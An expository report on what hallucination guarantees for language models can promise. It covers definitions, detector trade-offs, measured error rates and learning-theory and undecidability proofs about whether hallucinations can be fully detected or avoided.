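# Soundness and completeness in controlling AI hallucinations: what can be guaranteed and what has been measured

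## What a hallucination guarantee can promise

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely continuations of the text before it. Much of what it produces is true, but some is fluent, confident and wrong, which researchers call hallucination. According to *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation that read well but didn't match the source sentence. It now covers almost every kind of mistake a model can make. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None declined to answer, and all three gave wrong answers, which were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a closed-end investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

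People who build or sell systems on top of these models promise either that the system lets no hallucination through undetected or that a detector catches every one. A system can keep the first promise by withholding every answer, and a detector can keep the second by flagging every statement, but neither would be useful. Nobody can test either promise until its terms are spelled out in detail. Those terms mostly cover what counts as a hallucination, how many answers are withheld, and how many true statements are rejected.

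### Claims and references

A claim is one statement that a reader could check by itself. A response usually contains several claims, and the sentence "TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion" contains two, one about the revenue and one about the expectations. A reference is what a claim is judged against, such as the world, a supplied document, a company's policy or a formal theory. A hallucination is a claim in a model's output that is false or unsupported when judged against a stated reference.

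The reference must be stated because the same answer can count as a hallucination under one reference and not under another. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked where Sherlock Holmes lives and given a passage that says he lives at 221B Baker Street. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might mark it correct.

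Their definition makes the choice explicit through a reference world W, which specifies what is true, and a conflict policy P, which specifies which source prevails when two disagree. A truth function T uses both to label each claim c made in response to an input x as true, false or unknown. An output y hallucinates if and only if it contains at least one claim c with T(x, c) = false. A "view function" describes how much of W the model can access, but a false claim counts as a hallucination even when the model couldn't access the relevant facts. For example, Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, so a model that names Haruki Murakami hallucinates even if it has no access to the Nobel records.

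Claims with the value "unknown" are the hardest to classify. In Brunello's example, the source states that apples can be green, yellow or red. The response "apples could only be blue" contradicts the source, which the literature calls an intrinsic hallucination. The response "all apples are delicious" neither follows from the source nor conflicts with it, so its value is "unknown" and it is called extrinsic. An unknown claim does not automatically count as a hallucination under the definition of Liu and colleagues, but it does in much of the work on summarization. Here it counts as one when the guarantee promises support, but not when the guarantee promises only that nothing is false.

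A claim can be supported by its source but false, or true but unsupported, and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) builds this distinction into its comparison of hallucination benchmarks. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers from a leaflet that gives an outdated dose. A detector that checks for support will pass the answer if the assistant repeats that dangerous dose, and flag it if the assistant gives the current dose from its training data. The detector will have worked as promised in both cases. A buyer who takes "no hallucinations" to mean "no falsehoods" may have bought only faithfulness to their own documents, including any errors in them.

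Researchers also disagree about whether an expression of uncertainty can be a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors and put "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe" in a separate category. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. In the terms used here, "I don't know" makes no claim about the subject and so cannot be a hallucination. It is less clear how to classify a hedged wrong guess. Liu and colleagues advise against changing "X is likely true" to "X is true" when splitting a response into claims. This seems right,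 but it leaves a vendor free to hedge everything, so a guarantee should state how it treats hedges.

Loose definitions also make results hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, covered 21 sources but did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

### Generators, detectors and the four outcomes

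A generator is any system that produces claims, such as a model alone, a model with a search engine, or a whole product. A detector takes a claim, usually with the question and the reference, and either flags it as a hallucination or passes it. A filter is a detector that checks a generator's claims and withholds every one it flags.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The base rate of hallucination (the rate before any filtering) is then 5%. A detector flags 45 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones.

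| | Detector flags the claim | Detector passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 45 (catches) | 5 (misses) | 50 |
| Claim is true | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 950 |
| Total | 140 withheld | 860 released | 1,000 |

The filter reduces the share of false claims from 5% to 0.58%, or 5 of the 860 statements that remain. It also withholds 95 true statements, a tenth of all the true ones, and these make up about two thirds of everything it withholds. Reporting only the 0.58% or only the two thirds could give a misleading picture of the detector.

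A generator, with or without a filter, is sound if it releases no undetected hallucinations. A false claim released with a visible warning counts as detected. A detector is complete if it flags every hallucination, so that its recall, the share of hallucinations it catches, is 100%. The detector in the table has a recall of 90%, so it is not complete, and its 5 misses make the filtered system unsound.

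One of the two properties implies the other, but not vice versa. A complete detector flags every hallucination, so a filter that releases only unflagged claims releases no hallucinations. This holds however bad the generator is, as long as the detector and the promise use the same reference.

A sound system does not, in turn, provide a useful detector of false claims. Consider a program that answers questions about capital cities from a verified table and declines everything else. The program is sound, but it cannot check somebody else's statement about a birthday. Rejecting every claim that is not in the table would catch every false claim, but it would also reject nearly every true one. A useful complete detector would be more valuable than a sound system because it could filter output from any source, whereas soundness protects only the users of one system. It is also likely to be harder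 to build.

### Empty guarantees

A generator that outputs nothing is sound because it makes no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call a model that always answers "I don't know" degenerate, and they have to deal with this case before they can prove anything about errors. A detector that flags everything is complete, but on the 1,000 claims above it would catch all 50 hallucinations and raise 950 false alarms, leaving users with no claims to read.

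Something close to this happens in real experiments. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) tests detectors on models that describe sound recordings. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions. For one model on one dataset, that detector flagged every response, although only 50.2% of the responses contained a hallucination. Its recall was therefore perfect, but its precision, the share of flags that were right, was only 50.2%. The detector that the study proposes reached a precision of 68.1% and caught 83.3% of the hallucinated responses. Judged on completeness alone, the perplexity detector would still rank higher, even though it did not separate hallucinated responses from the rest.

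Generators in use fall somewhere between never answering and always guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and its o4-mini 1% of the time, according to the company's *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues report that more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy, because accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. They also tested a simple filter on four leading models, in which each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With the filter, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

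A figure for hallucinations therefore means little without a second figure. For a generator, this is the answer rate, the share of questions that still get a non-empty answer. For a detector, it is the false alarm rate, the share of true or supported claims that it flags. Withholding answers may also do harm. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that a filter can hold back a warning or a remedy that someone needed, so a safety assessment has to count what the filter blocks as well as what it lets through. They raise this as a possibility to examine and do not report a filter that has done it.

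### What a testable guarantee specifies

No one could test the claim "our system hallucinates less than 1% of the time", even though the filtered system in the table satisfies it, at 0.58%.

The 1% could be a share of claims, responses, or marked stretches of text. Suppose each response contains 20 released claims, and each claim has an independent 0.58% chance of being false, or about one in 172. The chance that the whole response is true is then (1 − 0.0058)^20, or about 89%, so about one response in nine contains something false. Without the filter, with 5% of claims false, only 36% of responses would be free of error.

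Real errors are not independent, so no formula converts an error rate per claim into a rate per response, and the rate per response has to be measured directly. A chart from August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both rates for several models. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The average response had 7.7 correct claims, so roughly nine in all, and if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. Part of the gap between 70% and 22.0% must exist because the lower figure excludes responses with only minor errors. Part of it is probably due to several errors occurring in the same response, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributes. For gpt-5-thinking the two rates were almost equal, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses.

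With finer units, the result depends on how the text is divided. Belikova and Rykov scored a single prediction, from a detector that marks hallucinated text, against labels for characters, words, named entities and whole sentences. The score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. When the unit is the claim, the rule for splitting text into claims sets the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a vendor who splits responses into many small, safe statements gets a lower rate for the same text.

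The guarantee must also specify its reference in enough detail that two people would reach the same verdict. That includes which document and version to use, what happens when the document conflicts with the world, and how to treat claims that the reference leaves undetermined. Facts change, so a guarantee about the world also needs a date. All of this can be exact in artificial settings. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in environments whose full state the benchmark's designers have specified, so claims about an environment can be checked against that state. In other settings, a human or machine has to judge claims against the reference, and will sometimes be wrong.

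The population of inputs also matters, because an error rate describes the kind of questions on which it was measured. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) finds that detectors that read a model's internal activations fail to generalize to data unlike the data they were tuned on. The paper recommends that developers tune a detector on one dataset, such as SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and test it on another, such as RAGTruth, which collects answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The advice also applies to buyers, since an error rate measured on trivia questions is weak evidence about the rate on insurance queries.

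A small average error on ordinary traffic does not limit the loss from hostile users. Suppose a share α of all uses comes from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ. If 1 use in 100 is hostile and half of those succeed, 1 use in 200 is a successful attack.

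Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest kind is that no released claim contradicts the reference on any permitted input. A single counterexample refutes it, and it needs a proof because no finite number of tests can establish it for an open-ended set of inputs. A weaker kind states an error rate and the probability that it holds, which statistical methods can provide by withholding doubtful claims. The weakest and most common kind is an average over inputs.

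An average can hide a group of inputs on which a detector does badly. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests a detector on the model LLaDA, with the threshold set to keep the false alarm rate at or below 30%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the detector caught 66% of errors. The paper sorts these errors into "Ghost" and "Flickering" errors, and the detector caught 58% of the first group and 92% of the second. These rates imply that about three quarters of the errors were Ghost errors. If a user's questions mostly provoke Ghost errors, the detector will miss about two in five, and the user could not tell this from the 66% average.

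A detector may be weakest on the task where people need it most. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects hallucinations from the internal states of a separate observer model, acknowledges that pooling all its test data makes every headline number look better. The detector did worst on summarization, where it ranked a hallucinated response above a clean one 77% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper considers a detector most useful for summarization, because surface checks rarely expose a summary's errors.

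With these details filled in, "less than 1%" might become: "Of the claims we release in answer to billing questions typed by customers in English, on average at most 1% contradict or go beyond the policy document of 1 March. To achieve this, we withhold about 10% of the claims that the document supports." A customer could draw a sample, label it and check whether this is true. Amer and colleagues similarly recommend writing rules that depend on the meaning or effect of a text as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

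### Words that change sides

The terms "sound" and "complete" confuse even experienced readers. They come from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them. For a checker, the meanings of both terms, and of "false positive", depend on what the checker is meant to establish.

The same software can be described as a verifier, which checks whether a claim is valid, or as a hallucination detector, which checks whether a claim is a hallucination. A false positive is an approved falsehood for a verifier and a flagged truth for a detector. Described as a detector, the device in the 1,000-claim example makes 95 false positives and has a precision of 32% (45 of 140). Described as a verifier, it makes 5 false positives and has a precision of 99.4% (855 of 860). A vendor can choose either description.

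Both conventions are common in the literature. Kalai and colleagues relate hallucination to a classifier that labels valid outputs "+". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that returns "SAT" when an output satisfies its instructions, so the dangerous error is returning SAT for an output that doesn't. Amer and colleagues call a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, which this report calls complete, and "permissive" if it raises no false alarms. Amazon treats soundness as a matter of degree, reporting it as a measured percentage for its checker of answers against formal rules. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), the detector gives one verdict on an entire generator instead of judging single claims, and a generator hallucinates if any of its possible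 outputs falls outside the set of correct ones.

"Coverage" causes similar confusion. Many papers on abstention use it to mean what this report calls the answer rate, while in statistics it usually means the probability that a set or interval contains the true value. A system can have 95% coverage in the statistical sense and answer very few questions.

| Where the term occurs | Term | What it means there | In the terms used here |
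|---|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues | sound guard | blocks every forbidden output | complete detector |
| Amer and colleagues | permissive guard | passes every permitted output | detector with no false alarms |
| Kalai and colleagues | "+" | the output is valid | a wrong "+" is a miss |
| Su and colleagues | SAT | the output follows the instructions | a wrong SAT is a miss |
| *From Attention to Semantics* | positive | the response contains a hallucination | a false positive is a false alarm |
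| *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* | "G hallucinates" | some possible output of G is incorrect | the generator G is not sound |
| Papers on abstention | coverage | share of questions answered | answer rate |
| Statistics | coverage | chance that a set contains the truth | no equivalent |

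## Whether a detector can catch every hallucination: the proofs

A detector that flags everything catches every hallucination, so a proof that perfect detection is impossible must also require the detector to pass true statements. Two recent proofs do this. In the first, the detector has no definition of what is true and must work it out from examples. In the second, there is an exact definition of which outputs are forbidden, but no program can apply it to every output.

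### Learning what is true from true statements

Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues set up the first problem as a game in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The game starts with a numbered list of candidate worlds, which may be infinitely long. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world, K, as the real one, and a set G of all the statements the language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

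In each round, the adversary shows the detector one statement from K. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but every statement in K must eventually appear. The detector can look up whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate world, and it can test whether statements are in G, finitely many per round. It then guesses whether G lies inside K and gets no feedback. The detector succeeds if, whatever K, G and order the adversary picks, all its guesses are correct from some round onwards. That round can come arbitrarily late, and there need not be any sign that it has been reached.

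Mark Gold introduced this standard of success in 1967 for a learner that reads sentences of an unknown language and must work out which language it is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if it settles on the right one after finitely many wrong guesses. Karbasi and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.1 that detection is possible for a list of worlds if and only if identification in the limit is possible for that list. In this setting, determining whether a model can ever output a falsehood is as hard as determining everything that is true.

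One half of the proof builds a detector from a learner that can identify K. In round t, the detector runs the learner on the stream, takes its current guess, and checks the first t possible statements. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed world. If G contains a falsehood, every report is correct once the learner has settled on K and the search has reached the first falsehood. If G contains no falsehood, the search finds nothing after the learner has settled.

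The other half turns a working detector into a learner. The learner discards a candidate world as soon as the stream contains a statement that the candidate lacks. This test can't rule out a candidate that contains all of K and something more, because no true statement will ever contradict it. So the learner also gives each remaining candidate to the detector as the output set of a language model, and the detector eventually reports that the oversized candidates hallucinate. The learner picks the lowest-numbered candidate that passes both tests, and after finitely many rounds that candidate is K.

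Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) observe in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a survey of research on Gold's model, that a learner cannot detect from true examples alone that its guess is too large. If a model outputs every truth and some falsehoods, its set of outputs is too large in this sense.

Dana Angluin found in 1980 which collections a learner can identify. Her condition is that every candidate world L has a "tell-tale", a finite set of statements from L such that no candidate containing all of them is a proper subset of L. Once the tell-tale has appeared in the stream, guessing L is safe, because no candidate strictly inside L fits what the learner has seen. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that the existence of tell-tales is not enough if the learner has to be a program. The program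 also needs a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale, although it need not indicate when the list is complete.

Some infinite collections meet the condition. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and candidate i is the set of all multiples of i. The number i is a tell-tale for candidate i, because any candidate that contains i also contains every multiple of i. A detector can take the smallest number it has seen as its guess for i and search G for numbers that are not multiples of that guess. If K is the even numbers and the model outputs the multiples of 3, the detector guesses 2 once 2 has appeared, and its search finds 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

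### A stream that never lets the detector settle

In other collections, an adversary can make any detector keep changing its answer forever. Suppose statement number i is "the register has an entry numbered i". For each n, there is a candidate world where the register stops at entry n, so K is {1, …, n}. In one further world the register never stops, so K is all the natural numbers. The model outputs every one of these statements, so G is all the natural numbers. It therefore hallucinates in every world except the one where the register never stops.

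The adversary begins by showing entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued forever, it would be a valid stream for the endless register, so a working detector must eventually output "no hallucination". Suppose it does so after entry 40. The adversary then shows 40 repeatedly. If this continued forever, the register would have exactly 40 entries and the model's statement about entry 41 would be false, so the detector must eventually switch to "hallucination". When it does, the adversary moves on to 41.

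| What the adversary shows | World that fits if this goes on for ever | Output the detector must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … as far as 40 | the register never stops | no hallucination |
| 40, 40, 40, … | the register stops at 40 | hallucination |
| 41, 42, 43, … as far as 95 | the register never stops | no hallucination |
| 95, 95, 95, … | the register stops at 95 | hallucination |

If the detector fails to switch at some stage, the adversary stays in that stage and the detector is wrong forever. If it always switches, the whole stream contains every number and the register never stops. The right answer was then "no hallucination" throughout, and the detector was wrong infinitely often. More computing power would not help, because the argument puts no limit on how the detector makes its guesses.

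In Angluin's terms, the endless register has no tell-tale. Any finite set of entries has a largest member m, and the smaller world {1, …, m} contains the whole set. Every finite register is its own tell-tale, so a single bad candidate is enough to spoil an infinite collection of good ones. Gold had already proved a general version, which Lange and colleagues restate: no learner can identify, from true examples alone, a collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. This rules out the regular languages, which are the patterns that the simplest automata can recognize. It also rules out every collection that includes them. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative". (Generating new true statements turns out to be much easier than identifying K, which the next section takes up.)

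In the game, the detector gives one verdict on a whole generator, whereas completeness concerns single claims. A complete detector does exist, even for the register. It flags every statement that has not yet appeared in the stream, and it never misses a falsehood because the stream contains none. But because the register is endless, it also flags, at every moment, infinitely many true statements that are still to come. No detector for such a collection can judge every claim correctly from some round onwards, because anyone could then identify K by comparing its verdicts with the candidate worlds one by one until only K fitted. So the first proof rules out a complete detector only if its false alarms must eventually stop.

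### What labelled falsehoods change

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds, including the register, if the adversary must also show false statements (Karbasi and colleagues, Theorem 2.3). In this second version of the game, the stream includes every possible statement, each correctly labeled as true or false.

The detector that proves this checks whether each statement labelled false is in G. It outputs "no hallucination" until it finds one that is, and "hallucination" from then on. If the model is truthful, no labelled falsehood is ever in G, so the detector is right from the first round. If the model is not truthful, G contains at least one falsehood, which has a definite place in the stream, and the detector is right once it reaches that place. It doesn't use the list of candidate worlds.

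In the register example, the adversary can no longer repeat entry 40 forever. It must eventually show entry 41 with a label, and if that label is "false", it settles the question. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates Gold's theorem that a learner can identify any countable collection from a fully labelled stream.

However, only the answer "hallucination" comes with proof, since anyone can confirm that the model can output the labelled falsehood. "No hallucination" means only that the detector has found none so far. After a million labels without a hit, the first falsehood in G may be statement 1,000,001, and the theorem puts no limit on how long it takes for one to appear. Lange and colleagues note that even in the collections where true examples suffice, it is in general undecidable whether a learner has reached its final guess.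 A vendor whose detector met the theorem's standard could therefore still never certify that the model does not hallucinate.

Labels also have to show which statement is false. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees only pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true, and is never told which one. Suppose there are two candidate worlds with no statement in common, one made up of a₁, a₂ and so on, and the other of b₁, b₂ and so on. A single statement known to be true would show which world is the actual one. But the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on fit both worlds, however many the learner sees. On error-free data, learners can identify strictly fewer collections of candidate worlds from such pairs than from true statements alone. A check that reveals only that two of a model's answers contradict each other gives roughly this kind of information, and sometimes less, because both answers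 may be false.

Errors in the examples can do as much damage. Another of their constructions has one candidate world for each possible statement s, in which everything except s is true. From a clean stream of true statements, a learner can find s by always guessing the earliest statement on a fixed list that has not yet appeared. If the stream may contain even one false statement, the adversary can show every statement, including s. That stream fits every candidate, so no learner can identify s. Karbasi and colleagues assume that the examples contain no errors, which makes the detector's task easier than it would be in practice, since the text that language models learn from contains many falsehoods. They leave the effect of wrong labels as an open question, but if one true statement in G were labeled "false", their own detector would permanently classify a truthful model as hallucinating.

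Karbasi and colleagues read Theorem 2.3 as support for expert feedback, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The theorem shows that labelled falsehoods can provide information that no number of true statements can. But it seems to support such training less to the extent that the ratings are used to improve the generator, because the theorem is about a detector that inspects a fixed G. It also assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a label. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples a detector needs among their open problems.

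### How far the first result reaches

Unlike the setting of a real detector, the game has no prompts, no probabilities and no limit on computing power. Without prompts, a statement is true or false regardless of the question that led to it. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to models with prompts but have not shown this. They also state that known techniques extend the results to data drawn at random.

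Karbasi and colleagues argue that simplifications like these make the negative result stronger, because a detector that fails under easy conditions should also fail under hard ones. That reasoning is fair for unlimited computing and clean examples, but not for the standard of success, which is much stricter than most users need. A model counts as hallucinating if a single falsehood lies anywhere in an infinite set of outputs, however unlikely the model is to produce it. Suppose the register stops at entry ten million and customers only ask about the first thousand. The detector's failure to settle on an answer would then not affect them. As future work, the paper suggests a more forgiving version in which the detector would only have to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

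Detectors used in practice tend to have more information than a stream of true statements. Many have a source document to compare with, or training examples that people have labelled as hallucinated. The impossibility result does not apply to these detectors, but the possibility result does not predict how well they will do after finitely many examples, so how much they miss has to be measured.

### Rules that no program can decide

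Amer and colleagues assume that a policy is already fixed, so a program does not have to learn what is true. The policy is a set B of forbidden outputs, and they ask whether a program can enforce it. For hallucinations, B would be the set of outputs that contain a false claim. The filter sees the prompt and the output, then blocks or passes the output. An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, so it is complete and raises no false alarms.

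A policy is decidable if some program can take any string and correctly report, in finite time, whether it is in B. Theorem 1 concerns a generator that can emit every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a generator, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If the policy is decidable, the filter can run the program that decides it. Conversely, if an exact filter exists, it can be used to build a program that decides the policy. Given any string w, the program runs the generator on each combination of prompt and random seed in turn until one produces w. This search must end because the generator can emit every string. The program then gives the filter w and the prompt that produced it. An exact filter is right about everything that a prompt can lead the generator to emit, so its verdict settles whether w is in B.

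The second part of the theorem is that every filter for an undecidable policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If the procedure above went wrong on only finitely many strings, a programmer could add a list of the exceptions, and the corrected program would decide the policy. A complete filter never passes a forbidden output, so its errors are all false alarms, while a filter that raises no false alarms must miss infinitely many forbidden outputs. The result also applies when the filter is itself a language model, however good the model is.

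Arithmetic provides a policy of this kind. Its sentences describe the natural numbers using addition, multiplication, "less than" and logical phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". The policy forbids every false sentence and no true one. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can list exactly the true sentences. With an exact filter, a program could make this list by going through all the sentences in order and printing those that pass. So no exact filter exists, and any filter that stops every false sentence also withholds infinitely many true ones.

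The trouble comes from sentences about all numbers, where checking case after case may never end. A program can check individual calculations like 17 × 23 = 391. Truth is also decidable for sentences that contain addition but no multiplication, so a product that emits only those sentences could have an exact filter. The negative result holds for any generator that can emit every sentence of arithmetic, even if it cannot emit every string.

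If a policy forbids infinitely many outputs and the generator can emit every string, no program can determine from the code of an arbitrary filter whether it is complete. Amer and colleagues prove this by attaching a filter to any given computer program. The filter passes an output of length n if the program halts within n steps, and blocks it otherwise. If the program never halts, the filter blocks everything and is complete. If it does halt, the filter passes every sufficiently long output, including some forbidden ones. A program that could test every filter for completeness could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. A vendor may still be able to prove that a particular filter is complete, so a buyer can ask for that proof.

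If a policy is undecidable, any filter that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some output. Restricting the generator instead doesn't solve the problem, because a generator that produces only true sentences of arithmetic leaves out infinitely many others that are true.

### What infinitely many false alarms cost

Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of the outputs that users see. Amer and colleagues show this with a construction that works for every policy, decidable or not. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small error rate, say 1%, some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 99% of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs in that set is complete, and the chance that it blocks a permitted output is below 1%. Their theorem therefore puts no lower limit on the average error of a filter, even one that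 catches every forbidden output.

This filter resembles a list of approved answers checked in advance. The construction shows that a suitable list exists, but not how to compile it, and for an undecidable policy no single program can produce the right list for every finite set of outputs. Such a list might be practical for a service that repeats the same few hundred answers, but it would be impractical for a general chatbot, which rarely produces exactly the same long text twice.

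The theorem also does not apply when a generator's outputs have a maximum length, as they do in real products. There are then only finitely many possible outputs, so there is a table that gives the correct verdict on each one, and that table is an exact filter. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) raises the same objection to an earlier proof that language models must make infinitely many errors. Xu argues that real inputs and outputs are finite, so the training data could in principle cover all of them.

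The table has little practical use because 100 possible characters and a limit of 1,000 characters allow about 10^2000 possible outputs. For an undecidable policy, no program can take a length limit and construct the matching filter, because such a program could be used to decide the policy for outputs of every length. Amer and colleagues also cite work by Ball and colleagues showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does. None of this proves that a particular product with bounded outputs lacks a practical exact filter, and Amer and colleagues do not claim that it does.

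The model also takes the policy as given, which is a large assumption for most promises about hallucinations. If a company promises only that answers will match a table of prices, its policy is decidable, so the theorem doesn't prevent a program from enforcing it. For a promise about truth in general, the company would have to write down a policy before anyone could ask whether a program can enforce it.

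### Detectors that have to generalize

The detector in Theorem 2.3 waits until somebody else has labelled a statement false and then checks whether the model can output it. A trained detector, by contrast, learns from a finite set of labelled examples and then has to judge new claims. Xu argues that it will therefore sometimes be wrong for the same reason the generator hallucinates, which is that both have to generalize beyond their training data.

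Xu's argument assumes an "open world", in which no finite experience guarantees what future cases will be like. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day, concludes that it always will be, and is then slaughtered. Similarly, a detector that has been right about every claim so far may be wrong when the questions change.

This is a good reason to doubt any promise that a trained detector is complete on unrestricted inputs, but a much weaker reason to avoid using one. Xu accepts that detectors can reduce some kinds of mistakes, and the detector in the earlier 1,000-claim example removed most of the false claims without being complete. Checking can also be easier than answering, for instance when the detector has the source document and the generator had to answer without it. The argument is strongest when the detector and the generator were trained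 on the same text and neither has another source of information, because an error in that text can then cause both to be wrong.

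## Whether a generator can avoid every hallucination: the proofs

A generator can always win one version of the game that detectors lose. The adversary again picks a real world K from a numbered list of candidate worlds and shows true statements from K one at a time. Instead of judging a model, the player must output a statement in each round that is true in K and has not yet appeared in the stream. Nobody tells it whether it was right. It succeeds if, from some round onwards, everything it outputs is new and true.

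Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of worlds, meaning one whose worlds can be put in a numbered list. They require each world to be infinite, because a generator would otherwise run out of new truths, so the result excludes the finite registers of the earlier example. A generator can therefore become sound even where Karbasi and colleagues proved that no detector can work.

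### Producing truths without identifying the world

One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows how this can happen. The statements are integers, and each world is a sequence of evenly spaced integers that either has a lowest number and goes up forever or goes on forever in both directions. No learner can identify K, because the adversary can extend the sequence downwards whenever the learner settles on a lowest number.

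A generator needs only two examples. If they are 10 and 16, then 22, 28, 34 and so on must all be true, because the gap of 6 is a multiple of the real spacing. These numbers belong to every world that fits the examples, so the generator can output them without identifying which world is real.

In other collections, the examples never make any new statement certain. Suppose each world also contains finitely many stray numbers that don't fit its sequence. The examples seen so far could then all be strays. The generator can still take the two largest numbers it has seen and add their difference to the larger one. Its output may be false if either number is a stray. But because the sequence is infinite, the examples eventually include two of its numbers that are larger than every stray. Every output is true from then on, though the generator can't tell when it has reached that point.

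The general algorithm also relies on guesses that eventually become safe. In round t it takes the first t worlds on the list and crosses out any that lack a statement from the stream. A remaining world is "critical" if it lies inside every remaining world before it on the list. The algorithm then outputs a new statement from the last critical world.

To see why this works, suppose K is world number 7. If one of the first six worlds lacks a statement in K, the algorithm crosses that world out once the statement appears. Eventually, all the survivors among those six contain K, so K is critical. Any critical world further down the list must lie inside K. The last critical world is therefore K or part of K, so everything in it is true.

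This guarantees soundness only after some unknown point. If the list of worlds is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can say in advance how many distinct examples the algorithm needs before all its later outputs are true. For infinite lists, their main theorem gives no such number, and the algorithm cannot detect that its errors have stopped. A vendor therefore could not use the theorem to certify on any particular date that a product had stopped hallucinating.

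The theorem also assumes that every example is true. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) let the adversary mix in falsehoods and leave out truths. They find that generation remains possible for every countable collection if and only if the contaminated share of the examples shrinks to zero. Training text with a steady 1% of false statements would not meet that condition.

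### What soundness costs in breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's standard accepts some useless generators. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. The general algorithm has a milder form of the same fault. It cannot detect whether it has reached K, so it keeps moving to smaller worlds, and for some collections its outputs make up a vanishing share of the truths in K. Breadth, the share of the truths that a generator produces, is this theory's closest equivalent to a product's answer rate.

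Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, require full breadth, meaning that the generator's possible outputs must eventually be exactly the truths it has not yet seen. They prove that no generator can achieve this for a collection that a learner cannot identify, provided that a program can check whether the generator can output a given statement. Such a program exists for any generator that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including current language models.

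The reason is that a learner could use a generator with full breadth to identify K. The learner could add the examples seen so far to the generator's possible outputs and compare the combined set with each candidate world, checking more statements in every round. Once the generator had settled, each wrong candidate would eventually disagree with the set on some statement, and the learner could pick the first candidate on the list that still agreed.

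Kalavasis and colleagues show that the task is no easier when the examples are random than when an adversary chooses them. Letting the generator miss finitely many truths doesn't help either, at least if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. Providing false statements labelled as false does help, as it does for a detector.

| Task | With true examples only | With labelled true and false examples |
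|---|---|---|
| Produce new truths, however narrow | possible for every countable collection of infinite worlds | possible for every countable collection of infinite worlds |
| Produce all unseen truths and no falsehoods | possible only if a learner can identify K | possible for every countable collection |
| Detect whether a given model can output a falsehood | possible only if a learner can identify K | possible for every countable collection |

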